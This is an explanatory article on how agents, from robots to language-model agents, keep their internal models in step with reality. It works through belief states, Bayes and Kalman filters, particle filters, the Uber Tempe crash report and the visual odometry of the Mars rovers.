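# Keeping an agent's internal model of its environment synchronised with reality

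## What an agent's internal model is and how it falls out of step

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a program that repairs faults in a company's software. An agent's internal model is the account it keeps of its situation, such as where the robot is in the flat or which files the program has already changed. The true state is how the surroundings actually are at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. When the internal model differs from the true state and the agent does not notice, it chooses actions that would suit a different situation from the one it is in.

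The longer an agent works without a person checking on it, the more chances its internal model has to fall out of step with reality. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model for technical work can run loosely defined engineering jobs for days. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of an error that nothing later repairs. A job of 10 steps then has about a 90 percent chance of finishing without such an error, a job of 100 steps has a 37 percent chance, and a job of 500 steps has less than a 1 percent chance. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of software agents on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, and found that failures of planning and memory came to dominate as the tasks got longer. They tested variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which newer models have since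 overtaken, so their failure rates are a poor guide to today's agents, but the risk of error still accumulates over long jobs with any model.

### Observing, deciding, acting

An agent works in a loop. It observes its environment, updates its internal model, chooses an action, carries it out, and observes again. An observation is the output of a sensor or program, or a screenshot. It is partial, it may contain errors, and it describes the environment only at the moment the agent made it.

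Roboticists call the same loop See, Think, Act. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), the See stage turns raw signals into local findings (an obstacle ahead, a wall to the left), the Think stage combines these over time into one estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it, and the Act stage turns a decision into motion. Because the loop then repeats, the robot can revise its plan when the next observation contradicts what it expected.

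In a real machine, the stages run in parallel at different rates. The textbook's example is a four-rotor drone that checks camera frames for objects about 30 times a second, plans its path 10 times a second and updates its three-dimensional map only about twice a second. Some parts of its internal model are therefore older than others. If the drone flies at 10 metres a second, it travels about five metres between map updates.

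Almost every environment is only partly visible to the agent in it. Chess is a rare exception, since both players see the whole board. In most card games, a player sees only one hand and the cards on the table, and has to remember which cards have gone. A robot's camera cannot see behind a wall. A program that opens a file learns what that file contained at that moment, but nothing about the files it has not opened. A single observation therefore seldom determines the true state, so an agent also has to rely on earlier ones. But it cannot consult its whole past, because it has access only to what it currently perceives and what it has remembered, according to *Agents and Environments*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*.

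Another part of that textbook, *Acting with Reasoning*, describes two extreme designs. One robot ignores its sensors and calculates its position from its own movements, which is called dead reckoning. If its wheels are 1 percent smaller than the size set in its software, it will be half a metre short when it calculates that it has travelled 50 metres. That is enough to miss a doorway, and the error keeps growing. The opposite design reacts only to current sensor readings and remembers nothing, so it has no outdated beliefs but cannot act on anything out of view. Practical agents combine inference with observation, often by keeping a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

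### Where the internal model sits

A robot's internal model is mostly numbers. It includes a map and estimates of the robot's position, heading and speed, usually with an uncertainty for each estimate. An engineer can print the estimated position, check it with a tape measure and say how wrong it is.

An agent's internal model is harder to find when the agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By itself it can only produce text, so to do anything else it makes a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps: the language model writes a structured request, such as the name of an operation and the file to apply it to, other software runs the operation, and the result comes back as more text. Requesting a change is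 therefore separate from the change happening, and the returned text is often the only evidence that the request led to the change.

The harness is the software around the model. It calls the model, passes each tool call to a program that can carry it out, and selects the text the model receives at the next step. That text has to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's leading models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent that reads files and web pages for hours can reach that limit.

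A language agent's internal model is spread across several places, and each fails differently. The context window holds the instructions, the agent's own messages and the results of tool calls, with old results alongside new ones. Models also recall text less accurately as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. When the window is nearly full, many harnesses have the model summarise its contents and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. The agent can then no longer see any detail the summary left out, even if that detail matters later.

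An agent may also keep notes, such as a to-do list or a progress file, outside the context window and read them back later. Some products insert stored memories at the start of every new session. A model playing the video game Pokémon kept tallies this way over thousands of steps. A note is only as good as the agent's judgment when it wrote it, and it doesn't update when the environment changes.

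Finally, the facts that the model learned in training stop at a date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 1 September 2026 as its release date, so its built-in knowledge was already two months old at release. Anthropic promises to keep the model available until at least September 2027, when that knowledge will be fourteen months old.

Even with a complete record of events, an agent still has to work out what is true now. Some harnesses keep such a record. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a permanent log of everything that happened sits outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Memory* that a long history mixes evidence about earlier states with the agent's own passing judgments, which makes it hard to pick out the facts that still hold. In their example,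 an agent records a microwave as both open and closed. Each entry may have been right when the agent wrote it, but together they leave it unclear whether a robot should open the door before putting a mug inside.

### Four ways of falling out of step

In the simplest case, an agent's model is wrong because the agent never saw a relevant fact. A family might pack no towels for a rented holiday flat because such flats usually have them, without reading the listing to check whether this one does. Software agents also fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming the usual case. In one of the failures that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent assumed that every table in a database had a "created_at" column and kept writing queries for columns that did not exist.

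In the second case, the agent saw a fact that later changed. A cook notices a full carton of milk at breakfast and plans pancakes for supper, but a flatmate drinks the milk at noon. The cook's belief is now stale, meaning it was correct when formed but no longer is. Age alone does not make a belief stale, since the cook has believed for years that the fridge is in the kitchen and is still right. The change to the milk was silent because the flatmate left no message. A database agent in the same collection encountered a silent change when somebody renamed columns while it was working. It kept writing queries from its earlier copy of the layout, and some ran without an error message but returned wrong results.

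An action can also fail to do what the agent assumed. A driver presses the button on the car key and walks into the shop, but the key's battery is flat and the car stays unlocked. The driver has recorded an assumed effect, which is a change entered because of the action, without checking the result. One of the agents in the study ran a command that the operating system refused for lack of permission. The returned text included the refusal, but the agent missed it and issued further commands that depended on the change it thought it had made.

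In the fourth case, the agent introduces an error into a correct record, so the model can become wrong even if nothing in the world changes. For example, a passenger reads gate B17 off the departures board, types B71 into her phone, and an hour later goes to B71.

Different checks catch these errors. Rereading the log can expose a miscopied entry, since the correct observation is still there, and it can also expose the refused command. It doesn't help the cook, who would find an accurate note about a full carton and become more confident. Only re-observation helps there, which means the agent spends time, money or an action to check something it already has a belief about. A fact the agent never saw isn't in any log, so the agent must first realise that it is assuming something.

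Real failures often mix the four and are harder to sort than the everyday examples suggest. Wang and colleagues put the renamed columns and the refused command in the same category, failures to deal with the environment. People who labelled the causes of failure in a trial set of 40 runs disagreed fairly often. Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

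### The state of the world and the way it works

An internal model can cover both the state of the environment and its dynamics, the rules by which the state changes with time and in response to actions. That a milk carton is half full is part of the state. That milk turns sour within days, and faster outside the fridge, is part of the dynamics. An agent can model the state well and the dynamics badly, or the reverse.

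*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent that tracks the current state of its environment well but has a wrong model of its dynamics. A laboratory agent has to make a compound X. It can heat, purify and analyse samples, and nothing in the example suggests that it loses track of what is in its flask. But it expects X to be stable up to 120 °C, and X breaks down at 100 °C, so the agent heats the sample and ruins it. The agent needed an experiment to correct this expectation, because X was intact until the heating and another look at the flask beforehand would not have revealed the error.

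Their system stores the two kinds of belief separately. The record of the current situation starts afresh with every task, while the rules about how the environment responds carry over, and only rules that have passed a test may influence a decision. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores described in text, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 42.5 percent of the tasks with the learned rules switched off and 66.4 percent with them on. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 44.8 and 76.1 percent. The comparison is between whole systems, so some of the gain may come from how the system uses the rules in planning and not only from learning them.

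Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found the reverse. The study tested a language model trained to imitate a running program by writing down each command in turn, followed by the value of every variable after that command. The test programs only shuffled the values of five variables, between 8 and 128 times. When the model wrote down the commands itself, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at every step, so that the model only had to work out the new values, it got the final arrangement right 90 percent of the time after 128 shuffles. The model could usually work out what each command does, but it sometimes wrote down a command that was not in the program and then carried out that command correctly.

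A smaller version with three variables shows why one mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong. Let a, b and c hold 2, 3 and 1. The program's next command swaps a and b and leaves c alone, so the result is 3, 2, 1. Suppose the model instead writes a command that gives a the value of c, b the value of a, and c the value of b. The result is 1, 2, 3. Every later command only rearranges the values, so applying the same commands to two different arrangements can never make them the same. The model's answer will therefore be wrong even if it copies all the remaining commands correctly.

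*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar split in board games, where models can state the right method and still play moves that fit a different position, while giving a plausible explanation for them.

Tracking usually takes both kinds of knowledge. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave agents a file system in which messages announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked or open. A file that starts locked and is switched three times ends up open. To work that out, an agent needs the starting state, the rule that a switch reverses the lock, and the number of switches. When the agents answered without first reasoning in writing, their reports of the locks became less reliable after a switch, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, tended to give the outdated value. Every message it needed was in its context, but it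 had not used them to work out the current state.

The dynamics also determine how long an agent can go without looking. An agent that knows how its surroundings change can infer the present from its last observation for some time, while one with the wrong rules moves further from the truth with every inference. Looking again at every step would avoid this, but each look takes time, money or an action, and an agent with a thousand files cannot reread them all before each edit. Anyone who builds or uses such agents therefore has to decide when the agent should look again instead of inferring. They also need a way to tell whether it is tracking its environment well. The agent's results are an unreliable guide, since it can finish a task by luck with a wrong model, or fail with a correct one because it planned badly.

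## Belief states: holding probabilities over what cannot be seen

When an agent infers the present from earlier observations, some of its conclusions are more certain than others, and it needs to record how certain each one is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A belief state keeps all three floors, each with a probability. If the robot stored only "fourth floor", it would have no reason to stop and read a sign.

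### Partially observable decision processes

Belief states belong to a mathematical description of acting on incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Take a software agent that accepts orders for an item in a warehouse it cannot see. Its POMDP has six parts:

- S, the possible states: the item is in stock or out of stock.
- A, the possible actions, such as promising delivery, refusing the order or querying a shelf sensor.
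- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the possible observations, here a sensor report of "in" or "out".
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only the observation o, not the state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

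A POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information, because almost any action can both change the world and reveal something about it. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions gains information but arrives later, and a robot that drives down a corridor and hits a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

### The Bayes filter

Let b(s) be the agent's current probability for state s. Over all states, these probabilities add up to 1. The Bayes filter keeps them up to date in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write as separate formulas. The prediction step works out what has probably happened since the last update, before the agent looks:

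b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

For each new state s′, the formula takes every state the environment may have been in, multiplies its probability by the chance of moving from there to s′, and adds up the results. The correction step then brings in the new observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / N

This multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of getting observation o if s′ were the true state. Dividing by N, the sum of those products over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

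Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the filter with four squares in a row. The third contains a star, and the other three look identical. A robot that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, but it stays put if a wall is in the way. It is equally likely to start on any of the three blank squares. It then tries to move east and sees no star.

The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. Since the robot sees no star, the correction step sets the third to zero and scales up the others to give 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no star, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though it has seen only identical blank squares.

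### An item that may have sold out

The warehouse item shows how a belief changes while nobody is looking. Let q be the probability that the item is out of stock. Suppose that an item in stock sells out at a rate of 0.05 per hour and that an item out of stock returns at a rate of 0.15 per hour. Then q rises by 0.05 × (1 − q) per hour because of items selling out and falls by 0.15 × q because of items coming back:

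dq/dt = 0.05 × (1 − q) − 0.15 × q = 0.05 − 0.20 × q

The two flows balance when q = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Call this long-run value q_inf, and let k = 0.20 be the sum of the two rates. The distance between q and q_inf shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so after a further D hours:

q(t + D) = q_inf + (q(t) − q_inf) · e^(−kD)

Suppose the agent gets a confirmed sighting of the item at nine in the morning, so q = 0. At two in the afternoon, q = 0.25 − 0.25 × e^(−1), or about 0.16. The gap between q and its long-run value of 0.25 halves about every three and a half hours. By nine the next morning q is 0.248, and the sighting has almost no effect on the agent's estimate.

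Suppose that at two in the afternoon a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time reports "out". The correction step compares two explanations. Either the item is out and the sensor is right, which has probability 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144, or the item is in and the sensor is wrong, which has probability 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084. The new q is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.084), about 0.63. There is still more than one chance in three that the item is on the shelf, because it was probably there before the report. If the sensor had reported "in", q would have fallen to 0.02.

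Without the prediction step, the agent would still have q = 0 from the morning. Since 0 × 0.9 is 0, q would stay at 0 however often the sensor reported "out". The step is easy to omit. Chattopadhayay and Halder admit that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted it, which gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change.

### Why the rest of the history doesn't help

An agent with a correctly calculated belief would not choose its next action any better by also keeping a full list of everything it has done and seen. The belief summarises that history, and statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. Control theorists were working on this problem by the 1960s, and the usual reference is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling and colleagues later set out the result for AI researchers.

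Under the Markov property, the chance that a plan leads to a given outcome depends only on the current state and the agent's future actions. Since the agent doesn't know the current state, it averages this chance over the possible states, weighting each by its probability. The agent's history affects the result only through these probabilities, which make up its belief. Two agents with different histories but the same belief therefore have the same chance of each outcome under any given plan, so the best plan for one is also the best for the other.

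In the tiger problem, another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. If it starts at fifty-fifty and hears the tiger on the left twice, its probability for "left" rises to 0.97. Six lefts and four rights, in any order, also give 0.97, because each right cancels a left. The agent can therefore forget the individual observations and remember only the difference between the number of lefts and rights.

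A belief state works only if the model behind it is right. If deliveries always arrive on Tuesdays, the constant return rate of 0.15 is wrong, and adding the day of the week to the state would improve the forecast.

Errors that occur together cause a similar problem. A second "out" from the shelf sensor would raise q from 0.63 to 0.94 if its errors were independent, but q should stay at 0.63 if the second report only repeats a stored copy of the first. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) describes this problem in a robot that measured distances with many sensor beams at once. People standing nearby often blocked several beams, so treating each beam as separate evidence counted the same obstruction several times. The paper suggests using fewer readings in such cases.

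Language agents usually work from the history itself. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two logs can support the same belief and still lead a language model to different actions because their wording or order differs.

Maintaining a belief takes little computation when there are few states, but finding the best plan takes a lot. A plan must specify the next action for every possible observation, so it branches at each step. The tiger problem has three actions (listen, open left, open right) and two observations, which makes 27 possible plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of these are never worth using, and Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm saves time by avoiding them. Large problems still need approximate methods.

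### What a single best guess gets wrong

A best guess doesn't include the probability that it is wrong, so an agent that relies on it alone can be too bold or too cautious. Suppose the warehouse agent earns 10 by promising same-day delivery of an item that is in stock and loses 100 if the item turns out to be missing. Five hours after the sighting, its best guess is "in stock", with a probability of 0.84. But making the promise then has an expected value of 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 100, a loss of more than 7. The promise has a positive expected value only while q, the probability that the item is missing, is below 1/11, or for about two and a quarter hours after the sighting.

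After the sensor's report, the best guess is "out", but there is still a 0.37 probability that the item is on the shelf. If a worker can walk there at a cost of 2 and the item is worth 10, the trip gains 0.37 × 10 − 2 = 1.7 on average, so the worker should still go.

In the tiger problem, an agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door without the tiger, a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, and a penalty of 1 each time it listens. If it hears the tiger once on the left and then opens the right-hand door, it loses 6.5 on average. If it hears the tiger twice on the left before opening that door, it gains 6.7 on average. Its best guess is "left" in both cases, so an agent that stores only that guess cannot tell whether it should open the door yet. The best long-run plan that Kaelbling and colleagues found is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times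 on one side than on the other. When listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the required difference rises to five.

### Three ways to store a belief

An item on a shelf has only two states, but a robot's position has infinitely many, and no computer can store a probability for each. Thrun and colleagues compare three ways of approximating the belief.

A Kalman filter stores the belief state as a bell curve, or the equivalent in several dimensions, with a centre and a measure of spread. It is fast, and it tracks a robot accurately when the starting position is roughly known and the errors are small. But it cannot represent the belief that the robot is on either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single bell curve fitted to those two possibilities would be centred between them, on a floor where the robot almost certainly isn't.

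A grid divides the map into cells and stores a probability for each, so it can represent any number of separate possibilities, but updating the cells takes a lot of computing time. In one comparison, a grid needed 4-centimetre cells to match the accuracy of a particle filter, but the computers of the time could not update a grid in real time if its cells were smaller than 8 centimetres.

A particle filter stores the belief as a large collection of guesses, called particles, each giving one possible position and heading for the robot. At every update, the filter draws particles from the previous collection, favouring those with a high weight. In the prediction step, it moves each particle according to the motion measured at the robot's wheels, plus a random error. In the correction step, it gives each particle a new weight based on how well its position and heading would explain the latest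 sensor reading. Particles become concentrated where the probability is high.

Thrun and colleagues tried this with a robot that had a map of an office floor but no information about its starting position. They began with 10,000 particles spread over the whole map. After the robot travelled about two metres, most of the particles were gathered in two places because the building's layout was symmetrical. Two metres later, the robot had entered a room that broke the symmetry, and most of the particles were close to its true position. In the accuracy tests, between 1,000 and 5,000 particles worked best. With more, the computer fell behind and missed sensor readings.

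### The kidnapped robot

In the kidnapped-robot problem, someone picks up a robot that has located itself accurately and puts it down in another room. Roboticists use this problem to test whether a filter can recover from a serious error. It is harder than starting with no idea of the position, because the robot begins with a confident but wrong belief.

An ordinary particle filter fails this test. All its particles are near the old position, and the correction step only reweights existing particles, so no sensor reading can give the new position any weight. An exact Bayes filter has the same problem with any state that has zero probability and that its model gives no way to reach, because multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero.

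Thrun and colleagues moved a simulated robot to a random position at step 100 and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The ordinary particle filter never recovered. A filter that also scattered some particles at random over the map recovered slowly. Their own method recovered fastest. It places some particles wherever the latest sensor reading suggests the robot could be, then weights them by how well they fit the earlier belief.

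Minerva, a robot that gave tours in a Smithsonian museum in Washington, was recording pictures of the ceiling when, after about 630 seconds, a large error appeared in its record of its own movements. The researchers never found a physical cause. When they ran the recording through the ordinary filter, it still had not recovered the robot's position at the end, almost an hour later. Both the filter with random particles and the new method did recover it. This was a single recording, but the result agrees with the simulations.

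Very accurate sensors can cause a similar failure. In a simulated search for an object, the ordinary filter had an average error of 238 centimetres when sensor noise was 1 percent, but did better at noise levels of 10 to 20 percent. A precise sensor makes nearly every particle look wrong, so if none is very close to the truth, the filter discards the nearly right ones along with the rest. The new method reduced the error to about 25 centimetres.

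Adding random particles makes some of the doubt artificial, so the belief no longer matches the probabilities that the evidence supports, even with an unlimited number of particles. This is usually an acceptable tradeoff for an agent that may be moved, restarted or misled without notice. The formula for the warehouse item needs no such addition, since both of its rates are above zero and q starts to rise as soon as the sighting is over.

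### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software classified her from moment to moment.

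The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

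| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
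| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 45 miles an hour and was about 74 metres away. Braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. But until the last second and a half, every path the software predicted for her kept her out of the car's way.

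New evidence about whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian is no reason to discard the record of where it has been for the past two seconds. A filter that maintained a belief state, holding probabilities for class, position and speed together, could have moved from "probably a vehicle" to "probably a bicycle" and kept its estimate that the object was crossing the road. Treating objects classed as "other" as stationary was also a mistake, because not knowing where an object is going is no evidence that it is standing still.

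The lost history explains only some of the software's errors. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds it had some history for Herzberg's current class and still predicted that she would follow the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It also wasn't designed to give pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before the final report, stated that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, though, the software could recognise pedestrians elsewhere, and might even predict a crossing from their movement if it classified them consistently, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

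Even after the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to hold back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in that case it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually instead of braking fully. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on.

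The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

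After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In the company's simulation of the same events, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment and avoided the collision. The new version also classified her correctly and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

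## Prediction, correction and the growth of error between observations

A toaster with a timer heats a slice of bread for two minutes, whether the slice is fresh or frozen. It works in open loop, meaning its actions don't depend on the result so far. An oven with a thermostat works in closed loop, because it measures its temperature and adjusts the heat in response.

Estimates can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An agent that runs only the prediction step of the Bayes filter has an open-loop estimate. Adding the correction step closes the loop. An open-loop estimate suffers from drift, the growth of error in an internal model that the agent updates by inference alone.

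### How error grows without observations

Dead reckoning from a robot's own movements is the standard example of an open-loop estimate. Suppose a robot measures each metre it drives with a random error of about 2 centimetres, sometimes too long and sometimes too short. Some of these errors cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances, or average squared errors, add up. Each metre adds 2² = 4 square centimetres, so after 100 metres the variance is 400 square centimetres and its square root, the standard deviation, is 20 centimetres. Because the variance grows in proportion to distance, the robot must drive four times as far for its typical error to double.

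A constant error never cancels out, so a robot whose heading is wrong by 1 degree ends up 100 × sin 1° = 1.75 metres to one side after driving 100 metres. The error grows faster if the heading also drifts, because the robot then veers away more sharply the further it drives.

| Distance driven | Random error of 2 cm per metre | Constant heading error of 1° | Heading error that grows by 1° per 100 m |
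|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.20 m | 1.75 m | 0.87 m |
| 200 m | 0.28 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 400 m | 0.40 m | 7.0 m | 14 m |

A filter that allows only for random errors will therefore overstate its accuracy. After 100 metres, its position estimate would have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, even though the robot would be 1.75 metres off course. The usual remedy is to estimate the heading error along with the position.

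### The Kalman filter for a single quantity

For a single quantity, the bell curve in a Kalman filter comes down to two numbers, an estimate and a variance P. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, give the equations for any number of quantities. With one quantity that a sensor measures directly, the prediction step becomes:

predicted estimate = a × old estimate

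predicted variance = a²P + Q

The number a is the factor by which the quantity changes from one step to the next. Any error in the old estimate changes by the same factor, so its variance is multiplied by a². Q is the variance that random disturbances add during the step. For a rover's distance along a track, a is 1, since an error of one metre is still one metre after the next stretch of driving. The rover also adds to its estimate the distance it has just measured with its wheels.

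The correction step then uses an observation whose errors have variance R:

innovation = observation − predicted estimate

K = predicted variance / (predicted variance + R)

new estimate = predicted estimate + K × innovation

new variance = (1 − K) × predicted variance

K is the Kalman gain. It lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the estimate moves towards the observation.

Suppose the rover's estimate has a variance of 1 square metre and the next stretch of driving adds 3. The predicted variance is 4, a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the sensor is equally accurate, R is also 4 and K is 0.5. If the predicted position is 100 metres and the sensor reads 103 metres, the new estimate is 101.5 metres. Its standard deviation is 1.4 metres, lower than that of the prediction or the sensor alone. If the rover repeats this cycle, the standard deviation after each correction settles at about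 1.5 metres. Without corrections, it would reach 17 metres after 100 stretches.

The innovation can also reveal faults. If the model is right, innovations average zero and their variance is the predicted variance plus R. Here that variance is 8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, so an innovation of 3 metres is unremarkable. A reading of 115 metres would give an innovation of 15 metres, more than five standard deviations. That would happen by chance less than once in a million readings, so it is far more likely that the wheels slipped, the sensor failed or the model is otherwise wrong. Smaller innovations can also indicate a fault if they keep having the same sign. A rover that repeatedly turns out to be 2 metres short of its predicted position probably has slipping wheels.

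Engineers have to add this alarm because the basic filter doesn't include one. The formula for the new variance doesn't include the observed value, so the variance is the same whether or not the reading fits the prediction. After a reading of 115 metres, the filter would move its estimate to 107.5 and still give a standard deviation of 1.4 metres.

### When observations go missing

Sinopoli and colleagues studied what happens when some observations never arrive, for instance because a wireless link drops them. In their model, each observation arrives with the same probability, independently of the others. When one is missing, the filter runs the prediction step and skips the correction.

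For the rover on its track, missing observations make the estimate worse, but the expected variance stays bounded as long as the probability that an observation arrives is above zero. When a is greater than 1, the system is unstable and old errors grow by themselves. For a culture of bacteria that grows by 25 percent an hour, a = 1.25. If a laboratory's estimate is 1,000 cells too low at noon, it will be 1,250 too low at one o'clock and more than 3,000 too low at five.

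Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the expected variance for such a system stays bounded only if observations arrive with a probability above a threshold:

threshold = 1 − 1/a²

For the bacteria, this is 1 − 1/1.5625 = 0.36. The laboratory needs more than 36 percent of its hourly counts to arrive.

The threshold depends on how quickly long gaps become rare and how quickly the variance grows during them. A single observation brings the variance below R, however large it was, so only the gap since the last arrival matters. If observations arrive with probability p, a gap one step longer is (1 − p) times as likely, but it multiplies the variance by about a². When (1 − p) × a² is 1 or more, the variance grows at least as fast as the gaps become rare, so the average variance has no limit. With a = 1.25, this product is 1.09 at an arrival rate of 30 percent and 0.94 at 40 percent. When the researchers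 simulated a system with errors that grow at this rate, the estimation error grew dramatically when 30 percent of observations arrived.

A more accurate sensor doesn't lower the threshold, since the formula does not include R. Faster error growth raises it. If errors double at every step, more than 75 percent of observations must arrive. An arrival rate just above the threshold can still leave a large error. In the simulated system, the predicted variance settles at about 3.2 if every observation arrives, but averages at least 16 if only 40 percent do.

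The formula gives the exact threshold for a single quantity. For a system with several quantities, applying it to the fastest-growing error gives a lower bound on the threshold.

The average error can be unbounded even when the error is usually moderate. *Heavy-tails in Kalman filtering with packet losses*, by Dey and Schenato, shows that in unstable systems with one quantity, if the error shrinks on average with losses included, it settles into a stable pattern in which very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. An engineer who can tolerate an occasional large error may therefore accept more missing observations than one who cannot.

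### Spirit and Opportunity on slippery ground

NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004. Engineers on Earth usually sent each rover one set of commands per Martian day, so the rover had to track its own position while carrying them out. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Maimone, Cheng and Matthies) gives the design goal as a position error of no more than 10 percent over a 100-metre drive.

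The rovers' basic method was wheel odometry, a form of dead reckoning that measures how far the wheels have turned. An inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, supplied the direction. This easily met the goal on firm, level ground but not on steep or sandy slopes, where the rover moved less than its wheels turned. Engineers call this shortfall slip and express it as a percentage of the distance the wheels turned. At 100 percent slip, the rover stays where it is. Spirit once recorded 125 percent on a slope of more than 25 degrees, meaning it slid back 25 centimetres for every metre its wheels turned forward.

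Visual odometry corrected the wheel-based estimate by measuring how the ground appeared to move:

1. The rover photographed the ground with a pair of cameras. Its software picked out distinctive points, such as the corners of rocks, and calculated their positions in three dimensions.
2. The rover drove up to 75 centimetres and took another pair of pictures.
3. The software used wheel odometry to predict where the same points should now appear, then searched nearby for their actual positions.
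4. It worked out which movement of the rover would best explain the difference, discarding points that did not fit and giving more weight to those it had located precisely.

If the software found too few points or no consistent answer, the rover kept its wheel-based estimate.

In a test on Earth, a model rover drove a 2.45-metre course over rocks, where slip reached 85 percent. The error from wheel odometry passed the 10 percent limit after 1.4 metres, while the error from visual odometry stayed below 1 percent of the whole distance. On Mars, Opportunity drove 19 metres up and across a slope over four days. Wheel odometry alone would have put the rover nearly 5 metres from the final position that visual odometry gave. There was no independent way to measure the true position on most Mars drives, so the tests on Earth are better evidence of accuracy.

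By March 2005, the visual odometry software had produced a motion estimate in 97 percent of Spirit's attempts and 95 percent of Opportunity's. But each step took nearly three minutes on the rover's 20-megahertz processor, which limited the rover to about 10 metres an hour. The drivers therefore used visual odometry mainly for drives of less than 15 metres on steep slopes, in sand or with a wheel dragging. Spirit had used it on 52 of its 184 driving days, and Opportunity on 75 of 172.

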